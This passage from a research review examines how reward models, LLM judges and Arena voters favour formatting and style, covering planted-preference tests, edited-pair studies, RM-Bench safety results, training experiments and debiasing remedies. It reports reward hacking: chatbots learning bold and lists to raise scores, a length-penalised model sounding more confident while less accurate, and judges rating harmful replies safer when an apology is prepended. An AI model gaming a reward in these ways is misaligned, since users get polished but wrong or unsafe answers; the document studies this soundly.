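The readable features captured less than half of the trained network's gain over guessing. A larger SAE barely helped, so the shortfall wasn't simply due to having too few features. The gap could be smaller on human votes, because Arena visitors are probably less consistent judges than language models, which leaves less for a good predictor to learn. The study also supports WIMHF in one respect, since two of its 18 readable features were about fulfilling sensitive or harmful requests instead of refusing. A different research team using the same design therefore found the distinction that was missing from ICAI's Arena list.

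Every discovery method is limited by the kinds of features it can represent. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that tests measurable properties of texts, such as length and the number of list items. The paper applies it to RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected replies for testing reward models. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the program's 95 candidate features was significant. The paper notes that a result like this could mean either that there are no patterns or that the program can't express them. WIMHF's failure to find a feature for dangerous errors on Arena has the same two possible explanations.

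### Planting a preference to see whether a method finds it

Nobody knows all the preferences behind real votes, so nobody can say what share of them a method has found. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating a preference themselves. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* for a method that searches reward models instead of votes.

Their method starts like ICAI. A language model reads several replies to a prompt, along with their scores from a reward model, and proposes properties that might explain the high scores. Other language models then rewrite replies to add or remove each property while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores both versions. The program keeps properties that raise the reward model's scores but that a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates unfavorably. It then generates variations on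 the most promising ones and repeats the process.

Repeated rounds of testing can find effects that the first proposals miss. One search started from the idea that spelling mistakes raised the reward model's score, but they lowered it by 0.40. Variations on the idea led to extra spaces between words, which raised the score by 0.91. ICAI tests only its first proposals, so it would have discarded the spelling idea without trying variations.

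To measure what the method misses, Wang and colleagues chose three properties that a simple text search can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using Markdown headings and using lists. They added a fixed bonus to the score of every reply with the chosen property, plus random noise to represent other influences on the score. Since they knew which property earned the bonus, they could measure the method's recall, which is how often the language model proposed that property.

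The model's recall was much higher when many replies had the property and many didn't than when nearly all or nearly none had it. This suggests that a method based on proposals should find Markdown more easily than refusals in Arena, since far more pairs differ in Markdown. The estimates are rough because each rests on ten trials. A method that succeeds in five of the ten could plausibly have a true recall anywhere between 24% and 76%.

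The strength of the preference mattered less than one would expect. The model still proposed the "Sure" opening when noise almost hid the bonus for it. Wang and colleagues infer that the model's proposals don't depend only on what separates high-scoring from low-scoring replies. It may partly be naming features that it would name for any chatbot reply, whatever the score. If so, a good result for headings or lists could overstate how well the method would find an unfamiliar preference.

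The reward model they studied, Skywork-V2-8B, also shows how a search over mixed prompts can miss a preference. Across a broad set of prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that raised its scores. When the prompts asked for how-to guides, the model also strongly favored lists. Averaging can hide a preference limited to one kind of request, and a preference for unsafe replies may be limited to the small share of requests where safety is at stake.

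Even a successful search may describe an effect too narrowly. On questions about invented events, the program proposed that quotations from named officials raised the reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general effect and tested invented details of any kind. These raised the score by an average of 2.52, although Claude preferred the replies with invented details only 16% of the time.

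Findeis and colleagues had already run a simple test of ICAI with planted preferences. They built 30 pairs around three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, with ten pairs for each rule. Given ICAI's constitutions, a language model reproduced 87% of the choices, compared with 38% without them. But each rule decided a third of the pairs without exception, which is an effect of 33 net votes per 100. The estimates on Arena are smaller, at 8.6 to 17 for formatting and around 5 for refusals, so this test provides little evidence about whether ICAI can find effects of that size.

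A more demanding test could use real Arena replies. Researchers would replace the votes with coin flips, then adjust them so that the reply with more Markdown wins 59.5% of the pairs in which the amount differs. They would then run ICAI and WIMHF many times. They could repeat the test with refusals winning 34.5% of the time, and with a preference that neither method's language models would be likely to suggest, such as choosing the reply with the more dangerous instructions. The share of runs in which each method reports the planted preference would show how strongly its failure to report a preference suggests that the preference is absent.

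## Controlled edits that change only style or only content

Researchers can test how formatting affects preferences by adding it to a reply or removing it, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking a judge to choose between the two versions. This can show whether a losing reply would have done better with headings, which recorded votes can't. Both versions answer the same prompt and contain the same information, so if judges consistently prefer one, the edit is the cause. Model strength and answer quality, which could explain much of the Markdown effect in the vote regressions, are the same for both versions.

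It is hard to change a reply's style without also changing its content. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and a model told to add a list may also drop a caveat or tidy a clumsy sentence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rewriting twice. GPT-4o turns a reply into a more structured version, then rewrites that version to remove the structure. Judges compare only the two rewritten versions, so any general polishing should largely cancel out.

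The usual result is a win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the feature. When the judge is a reward model, the win rate measures how consistent a preference is, but not how strong. If a reward model added 0.01 to the score of every reply with bold text, bold would have a win rate of 100%, although under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 0.01 means the bold version has a barely above 50% chance of being preferred.

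### Formatting with the content held fixed

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues counted formatting in votes and also tested it directly. They collected replies to Arena prompts from seven small open models, kept those with a given pattern, and removed the pattern to make a second version of each. They made 200 pairs for each pattern. All seven judges were models. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

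| Judge | Kind of judge | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained to compare replies | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| Pairwise-model | Preference model that compares two replies | 97% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | Reward model | 77.5% | 84% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model that scores several qualities | 98% | 50.5% |
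| Zephyr | Chatbot, scored with the DPO formula | 37.5% | 50% |

With 200 pairs, a judge with no preference would usually choose the formatted version between 43% and 57% of the time. Six of the seven judges therefore favored bold, and five favored lists. ArmoRM almost always chose bold text but was indifferent to lists. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases, favors bold less strongly than FsfairX does but favors lists more strongly.

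Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content. They give these as examples and don't report how often it happened.

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 short English questions from Arena, leaving out offensive ones, and made an edited pair for each. Three paid participants judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged the pairs. The researchers repeated the procedure for length, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with different questions for the last two.

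The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. This is the best evidence that people like structure for its own sake and don't just prefer the better answers that tend to come with it. Reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of the structure pairs, compared with more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time and the reward models 47.5%. (For vagueness, the human judges were three of the researchers themselves.)

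Reward models share people's general preference for structure, but the low disagreement between them is little evidence that the models distinguish questions that suit a list from those that don't. If people and reward models each chose structure 89.5% of the time, but independently, they would still disagree on only 2 × 0.895 × 0.105 of the pairs, or 19%.

In pairs edited to differ only in length, people chose the longer version just 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People liked structure and disliked length in the edited pairs, yet length mattered far more than formatting in LMSYS's regression of Arena votes. The likely reason is that GPT-4o had to lengthen replies without adding content, which produces padding, while longer replies on Arena usually contain more information. Much of the length effect in votes may therefore be a preference for extra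 content, whereas at least some of the formatting effect is a preference for formatting.

Some details of the study probably raised the figure for structure. The instructions told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses" and to justify each choice in writing. When two replies contain the same information, layout is the obvious difference to write about. The participants were also experienced raters who had passed a test for AI-related tasks, unlike most visitors to Arena. The paper's appendix also gives the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure belongs. This is probably a copying error, because participants would have had little reason to prefer one version so strongly if both had kept their structure.

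In some preference datasets, annotators are told to reward formatting. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset with human labels, annotators should rate a reply "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or if there are major differences in readability and formatting. A preference for formatting in such a dataset therefore partly reflects what its developers wanted. The rules quoted here don't settle which reply to prefer when the better-formatted one contains the major mistake.

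### Why edited pairs give such large numbers

A win rate of about 90% is far above the 59.5% that WIMHF found for Markdown on Arena. It is also above the 65.5% rate at which replies with a list beat replies without one in a sample of such pairs from the data used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models. The same preference could still produce all three figures. Replies in ordinary pairs also differ in accuracy, tone and detail, any of which can outweigh a list, while replies in an edited pair differ in almost nothing but the edited feature.

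Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of replies and asked language models which of two replies was safer. When GPT-4 Turbo compared replies with copies that included the apology, the copies' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 97 percentage points. Adding the apology to all of one chatbot's replies raised its win rate against a different chatbot by only 15 points. Edited pairs can show whether a feature influences a judge, but they exaggerate how often it decides an ordinary comparison.

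### Does style outweigh safety for language-model judges?

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, conclude that language models acting as judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 500 questions with those of an older version of GPT-4. They changed the judge's instructions so that it rated each pair on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, all of them language models, these were the correlations between chatbots' scores on each criterion and their overall scores:

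| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The 0.999 correlation has little to do with formatting. The instructions define good style as varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, and tell the judge to penalize unnecessary or long lists. The judge also wrote its style rating and verdict in the same answer, so it may have chosen ratings that fit the verdict it was about to give.

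The safety figure is no better as evidence. Most of the chatbots had nearly identical safety scores, probably because few of the questions invite a harmful answer. A correlation can't show how much weight a judge gives to safety when safety scores hardly vary. Similarly, an employer may refuse to hire drivers with convictions, but convictions won't predict who gets the job if no applicant has one.

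Feuer and colleagues also edited the highest-scoring chatbot's replies and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. An obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered the chatbot's score by 96%, and compressing its replies lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each reply lowered the score by 13%, and making the wording repetitive lowered it by 8%. These results suggest that the judge gave more weight to tone and length than to a factual error. But GPT-4o mini is a fairly weak model and may have missed some of the errors, so the 13% drop may understate how much it penalizes the errors it detects.

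None of the edits made a reply unsafe, and none was designed to add or remove headings, lists or bold, so the study doesn't test whether judges prefer formatting to safety. Its training results show little sign of a trade-off. The chatbot whose score from the judge rose most after preference training, from 18.0 to 40.8, also improved on safety tests, from 43.9 to 48.9.

### Harmful replies that sound like refusals

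Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study included unsafe replies. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and the researchers collected 2,303 pairs of replies from various chatbots. People judged only the original pairs, while 11 language models judged the edited versions.

In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the chatbot writes them. The edited reply adds an apology and a statement that the chatbot can't respond, followed by the same tweets. Nine of the 11 judges tended to rate replies edited this way as safer than the originals, by margins of 39 to 97 points. Command R tended to rate the originals as safer, by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

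Rewording a reply to make it longer had much less effect, changing win rates in comparisons between different chatbots by no more than about 2 points. This is some evidence that length doesn't distort safety judgments much, though the judges were asked which reply was safer and might have reacted differently if asked which was better. The researchers showed that one element of style, the wording of a refusal, can distort a safety judgment even when the judge is looking for safety, but they didn't test Markdown.

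### Style and safety varied together

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the test this question needs, with reward models as the judges. Each prompt has a good reply and a bad one, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Comparing every good version with every bad version gives nine pairs. The replies have the same style in three pairs, the good reply has the richer style in three, and the bad reply has the richer style in the other three.

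The safety part has 441 prompts. For 284 harmful requests, such as how to get past a bank's security system, the good reply refuses and the bad one, written by an uncensored model, helps. The other 157 requests only sound alarming, such as how to bomb an enemy base in a video game. For these, the good reply answers and the bad one refuses.

Four of the reward models were trained from the same 13-billion-parameter model on different preference datasets, which Liu and colleagues describe as comparable in size. The table shows how often each chose the refusal when the request was harmful. It also includes a DPO version of one of the four and the model with the highest overall benchmark score.

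| Training data | Refusal has richer style | Same style | Harmful reply has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 89.2% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Nectar (labels from a language model) | 95.5% | 88.2% | 70.0% |
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer sites) | 86.2% | 49.2% | 16.6% |
| Arena votes from 2023 | 87.1% | 45.5% | 8.3% |
| Nectar, trained with DPO | 97.1% | 84.5% | 39.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's data | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

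The reward model trained on Arena votes almost always chose the reply with the richer style, whether it refused or helped. When the styles matched, it chose the refusal for 45.5% of harmful requests and 23.1% of harmless ones. The harmfulness of the request therefore had some effect on its choices, but the model still chose the harmful reply slightly more often than the refusal, so it had no preference for safety that style could override.

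The reward model's preference for style could also make it too cautious. On the harmless requests, it chose the helpful answer 76.9% of the time when the styles matched, but only 31.4% when the refusal had the richer style. Pasch similarly found that longer refusals did better on Arena. A chatbot trained with this reward model could learn to write elaborate refusals as easily as elaborate harmful answers.

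The Nectar model trained with DPO is a clearer case of style overriding safety. It chose the refusal 84.5% of the time when the styles matched but only 39.4% of the time when the harmful reply had the richer style, so style reversed its preference for refusing. The reward model trained on the same data still chose the refusal 70% of the time in the same situation.

HH-RLHF had the opposite result, with style making almost no difference. One reason may be that a reward model learns little about layout from the dataset's short replies. Another may be its thousands of comparisons about harm, which the Arena votes lack. These explanations are hard to separate because the two datasets differ in both respects.

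"Richer style" covers more than formatting. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content, but across all the safety prompts, harmful and harmless, the good replies averaged 172 tokens in plain text and 385 with Markdown. In a published example, the short refusal is a single sentence, while the Markdown version adds advice on contacting the bank and securing one's accounts. The harmful replies also get longer and give more detailed instructions. The published safety scores average the three comparisons in each group. These scores show that presentation and detail together can reverse a reward model's choice, but not that headings and bold text alone can.

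The best reward models in the study handled harmful requests well. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B chose the refusal in 97.2% of the comparisons where the harmful reply had the richer style. It did far worse on factual errors. On the benchmark's general-knowledge questions, where the bad reply contains a false statement, it chose the correct reply 80% of the time when the styles matched and 34% when the wrong reply had the richer style.

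This contrast matters for the bathroom-cleaning question, where the long, well-formatted reply recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. A refusal is easy to recognize from its wording, but a dangerous mistake may differ from good advice by only a few words. The bleach advice is more like the factual errors in RM-Bench than like a harmful reply paired with a refusal, so a reward model could score well on the safety part and still prefer it. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, and all their reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

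In one example from the same paper, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same error. The wrong word lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. On the Bradley–Terry scale, though, the longer wrong answer's lead of 0.18 corresponds to only a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

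### What people do when a reply may cause harm

There seems to be no published experiment in which people chose between a plain, safe reply and a well-formatted, unsafe one. The nearest evidence is observational and comes from doctors and other clinicians. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected clinicians' votes between chatbots' answers to medical questions, and ratings of each answer's harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. The clinician who voted on a comparison also rated its answers, and 5,168 comparisons had the ratings needed for a detailed analysis.

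The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study chose the more harmless answer in 54.0% of votes and the less harmless one in 4.0%. In the rest, the two answers had equal harmlessness ratings. When the ratings differed, the clinicians therefore chose the more harmless answer about 93% of the time. The same calculation for accuracy gives about 97%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, partly because the chosen answer was no more harmless than the rejected one in 46.0% of votes, but the ratings were equal in most of those votes.

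These percentages may be too high, because people who have just picked an answer may rate it more kindly. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with trained readers knowingly choosing polish over safety. The study can't rule out that polish stopped some clinicians from noticing the harm, because their ratings wouldn't reflect harm they missed.

The paper also reports that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588 on a measure where 0 means no better than guessing, while accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. All the features combined scored only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily in what they explain. Calling completeness a surface feature is odd in medicine, where an incomplete answer may leave out a warning. The analysis didn't measure headings, lists or bold.

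A direct experiment wouldn't need many people. Researchers could write two answers to the question about cleaners, one with the bleach advice and one without, and prepare a plain and a formatted version of each. Each participant would see one pair and choose the reply they preferred, with instructions that didn't mention layout or safety. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the safe answer won 62% of votes when both replies were plain and 43% when only the unsafe one was formatted. About 110 votes per pairing would give an 80% chance of detecting that drop. About 400 votes on the second pairing would usually be enough to show that the unsafe answer wins a majority.

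The experiment should use many questions, because the danger in any one of them could be unusually obvious or obscure. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards whether they noticed the danger. Participants chose formatting over safety only if they saw the bleach advice and still preferred the tidy list. Those who missed the advice need a clearer warning.

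## Training experiments on formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues tested how preference data could lead chatbots to overuse formatting. They added preference pairs that favored bold text and lists to a dataset, trained a reward model on it, and used that model to train chatbots. A few hundred added pairs gave the reward model a strong preference for this formatting, and the chatbots used far more of it.

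### Planting a preference in the data

Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labeled, and deleted those containing the kind of formatting they wanted to test. They then added pairs of a formatted reply and the same reply unformatted, always labeling the formatted one as preferred. They trained reward models on these mixtures, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot, and tested them on 200 pairs whose replies differed only in formatting.

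| Planted pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% about 500.

So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two replies in a planted pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can fit the label only by scoring the formatting higher. The researchers had also removed the pairs that could have contradicted this preference. Arena votes are much less consistent, since the reply with more Markdown won only 59.5% of the time in WIMHF's analysis. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of data can create a preference when nothing contradicts it, but not that 500 pairs would change a reward model trained on ordinary votes as much.

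### From the reward model to the chatbot

Zhang and colleagues next trained chatbots with a reward model that had learned from planted pairs of both kinds. They compared three training methods:

- **Offline DPO:** The chatbot writes five replies to each of about 60,000 prompts. The reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the chatbot on those pairs.
- **Online DPO:** The researchers split the prompts into three batches. After training on one batch, the updated chatbot writes the replies for the next.
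- **PPO:** With this reinforcement-learning algorithm, the chatbot writes new replies throughout training.

The table shows how many of each chatbot's replies contained bold text or lists. It includes two chatbots from other groups that started from the same model but used reward models without planted pairs.

| Chatbot | Replies with bold | Replies with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
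| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Another group's online DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Another group's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Ordinary preference data can evidently have the same effect as planted pairs, since a chatbot from another group used bold in 41.5% of its replies.

Online DPO increased formatting more than offline DPO. After its first batch of 20,000 prompts, the online chatbot formatted about as much as the offline one after all 60,000. A likely reason is that the starting model almost never used bold. If its replies were independent, a set of five would include a bold one less than 2% of the time, so offline DPO had few chances to learn that bold scores well. Online DPO had more chances with each round, because the updated chatbot used bold more often.

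The researchers also reset the point of comparison after each round, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model applied only to the latest round's changes. This reset may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

The chatbots learned more than formatting. Online DPO raised the model's score on a set of grade-school math problems from 76.9% to 80.5%, although PPO lowered it to 73.6%. Online DPO also raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.2% to 33.1%. That gain is harder to interpret because the judge is a version of GPT-4 and may itself favor bold text and lists.

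A reward model can increase formatting even without further training of the chatbot. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n replies to a prompt and the reward model selects one. As Zhang and colleagues increased n, the share of selected replies with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are smaller than those from training, probably because best-of-n can only select from replies the chatbot already tends to write.

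### Why training amplifies a small preference

The standard formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how a slight preference can produce a large change. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain, the ideal result of training is a chatbot that gives each reply a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose bold text adds 0.3 to a reply's score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the bold version would win 57% of votes against the plain one. If β is 0.1, the value in Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs, training would multiply the odds of a bold reply by e^3, or about 20. If 5% of replies contained bold before training, about 51% would afterwards. This estimate assumes that bold is unrelated to anything else that affects the score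 and that training fully optimizes its objective.

The same formula makes correct answers more likely if the reward model scores them higher. But if the chatbot answers a hard question correctly once in a million attempts, multiplying the odds by 20 still leaves it wrong almost every time. By contrast, it can add a heading or bold a phrase in almost any reply. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that changing the format is easier than improving the content.

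Votes also don't show how much formatting is enough. If a voter prefers three headings to none, we don't know whether they would like ten, but a reward model may learn from such votes that more headings are always better. Training can then lead the chatbot to use much more formatting than the replies people judged.

### Removing formatting from the data or the score

The simplest remedy is to delete every pair in which a reply has the unwanted formatting. Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of their pairs, and the resulting reward model was less accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Deleting the pairs also may not solve the problem. In the planting experiment, the reward model trained without any bold replies still favored the bold reply 57.5% of the time, slightly more than chance would explain, and a chatbot trained with this kind of reward model still increased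 its use of formatting. The reward model may have learned to reward qualities that often accompany lists, such as length or a clear order.

Their alternative gives each reply two scores, one for quality and one for format. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the preferred reply. An extra penalty discourages the quality score from rising or falling with the number of bold words or list items, and encourages the format score to rise with them. The reward model then uses only the quality score. (The paper names the format score at this point, evidently by mistake.)

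The first version worked poorly for bold because so few replies contained it. Many training batches had no bold text, which made the correlation unstable. The researchers solved this by grouping the pairs that contained formatting and skipping the extra penalty for the others.

| Remedy | Bold wins | Lists win | Chat accuracy | Hard chat accuracy | Safety accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
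| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Delete formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores, bold only, first version | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two scores, bold and lists, grouped | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting the formatted pairs lowered safety accuracy by 7.6 points, while the grouped version of the two-score method lowered it by 0.2 points. Discarding data to remove a bias toward formatting can therefore make the reward model worse at recognizing safe replies.

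Bharadwaj and colleagues added data instead. They found pairs in which neither reply had a certain feature, such as a list or jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply. They kept the other reply as the winner, so the new pairs taught the reward model that the feature doesn't make a reply better. They also mixed in ordinary Arena examples to keep the training data from becoming too artificial.

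Averaged over five features, disagreement between the reward model and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward model and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

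For structure, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward model's preference for structured replies had been about as strong as people's, and training on the new pairs weakened it. Developers should check whether a reward model favors a feature more than people do before training it on such pairs, because the training can otherwise create a mismatch.

### Newer remedies and the risk of overcorrection

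Several methods from 2026 adjust a finished reward model instead of training a new one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used sparse autoencoders to find reward-model features that respond to Markdown. They compared 500 formatted replies with plain versions containing the same words, then switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, held fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons at fixed values, choosing those that tracked length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other properties of the text. The method in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead retrains the reward model after changing how much each training pair counts.

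All three studies used RM-Bench, in which either the good or the bad reply can have the richer style. The table also includes corrections for length alone.

| Reward model and remedy | Good reply has richer style | Same style | Bad reply has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, no remedy | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, fixed neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| GRM, length correction | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
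| FsfairX, no remedy | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX, length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| Tulu 3, no remedy | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu 3, its own Markdown features off | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Tulu 3, features found in another model off | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |
| *Patterning in Practice*, no remedy | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
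| *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted pairs | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% |
| *Patterning in Practice*, length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in all three columns. A lower score in the first column therefore does not necessarily mean the model got worse, because style had been helping it choose the good reply. The middle column shows more directly whether the model can still judge content.

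By this standard, the length correction worked almost perfectly on GRM but went too far on FsfairX, which then favored the plainer reply. Fixing neurons avoided overcorrection mainly because it changed very little. Switching off Markdown features reduced the influence of style without removing it. Averaged over six reward models, it raised accuracy by 7.3 points when the bad reply had the richer style and lowered it by 5.1 points when the good reply did. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point when the styles matched.

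Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average internal difference between formatted and plain replies. This reduced the accuracy of five of the six reward models on RM-Bench's safety questions to between 44% and 55%, close to guessing, although all had scored above 83% before. Switching off individual features lowered safety accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Signals about formatting can evidently overlap with signals about safety inside a reward model, so a crude correction can remove both.

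The best remedy depends partly on whether length counts as a benefit. Shinoda and colleagues used their adjusted reward models to label training data for two chatbots. Compared with the unadjusted reward models, a simple length penalty lowered the chatbots' ordinary AlpacaEval win rate in all four combinations of reward model and chatbot, but raised the length-adjusted win rate in all four. Fixing neurons raised the ordinary win rate in three of the four combinations and raised the length-adjusted win rate by less than the length penalty did.

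*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edited only the reward model's final layer, which outputs the score. The researchers tested five reward models on Arena votes in which style and the voter's choice conflicted. The edit raised average accuracy by 18.0 points, and one model improved from 20.3% to 56.1%. Because the test included only these conflicts, any shift away from favoring style would raise accuracy, even an overcorrection, so the gains partly reflect the choice of pairs. The researchers also trained chatbots with an edited reward model. An independent language-model judge found that their replies had less padding and flattery, with similar overall quality.

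Even a successful correction can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long replies, which reduced the average length from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both near their original levels. The researchers argue that the model could no longer raise its score by writing longer replies, so it raised it by sounding confident. Shorter replies may also have left less room to work out an answer. Either way, the penalty did harm that a check of length alone would have missed.

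The researchers reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They also prove that a test on a fixed set of replies, such as RM-Bench, can't always detect it, because the problem may appear only in the replies the chatbot writes after training. They recommend checking the trained chatbot for changes in length, confidence and flattery, as well as for correct answers. A developer concerned about safety should also check whether it still includes warnings, which are easy to cut when every word lowers the score.

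### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement cited an Arena score of 1417, which was earned by an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released model. Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, added the public version to the site and updated their rules.

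Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions and that the Llama 4 version it entered in Arena was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had entered the model under a name containing "Experimental". Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied accusations of manipulating benchmark results. AINews reported that the public version later ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

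Findeis and colleagues used the released contests to measure how the two versions differed. They gave the public version the same prompts and had a language model compare its replies with the Arena version's. They measured strength as in their analysis of votes, so a value of 0.97 means the Arena version showed more of a trait in at least 97% of pairs.

| Trait | Strength in the Arena version |
|---|---|
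| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| More actively engaged with the user | 0.95 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More avoidant in tone | −0.07 |

In the same researchers' sample of Arena votes, verbosity had a strength of only 0.16 and structured formatting 0.17. If Meta used votes like these to tune the experimental version, a modest preference among voters produced a nearly constant pattern in the chatbot's responses. But the companies' statements don't describe how Meta trained it, and it differed in so many ways that the effect of formatting alone on its rank is unknown. The Arena version also followed requested formats less strictly, so some of its extra formatting may have contradicted users' requests.

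The comparison offers little evidence that the experimental version gained votes by being less safe. Its tone was only slightly less avoidant, and refusing was not among the five traits in which it trailed the other version most.

### When formatting is a benefit and when it is a fault

One objection to all these remedies is that people do like formatting. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, so a chatbot that learns to write one has improved. The edited pairs support this objection, since people chose the more structured version about as often as reward models did, even when the information was the same. Zhang and colleagues accept that some of this preference may be intrinsic to people, but argue that it still causes problems when training exploits it. Sun and colleagues suggest that switching off Markdown features can remove signals that a reward model uses to judge clarity.

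Formatting is a fault when it doesn't help the reader. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the category of a news headline. Both replies are "Arts & Culture", but the preferred one is in bold, which adds no information. A chatbot trained on many such choices could learn to use bold even when there is nothing to emphasize.

Formatting bias is more serious when it helps a wrong answer win. Shinoda and colleagues give an example with two answers to why leaves change color in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other is long, uses bold and includes a made-up "autumn hormone". A reward model scored the false answer only 0.016 higher, which predicts that raters would split almost evenly. But when a developer uses the reward model to label training pairs, it labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred however small the difference, and the chatbot learns from the false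 answer.

Developers could test whether their chatbot uses too much formatting by removing some of it from replies and asking people which versions they prefer. They should do this separately for different kinds of request. They could also test whether readers notice errors and warnings as often in each version. In a reply to the question about household cleaners, bold type would help if it drew attention to the warning about bleach and vinegar, but it would do harm if it made the dangerous recipe look more trustworthy.

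## Training experiments on safety

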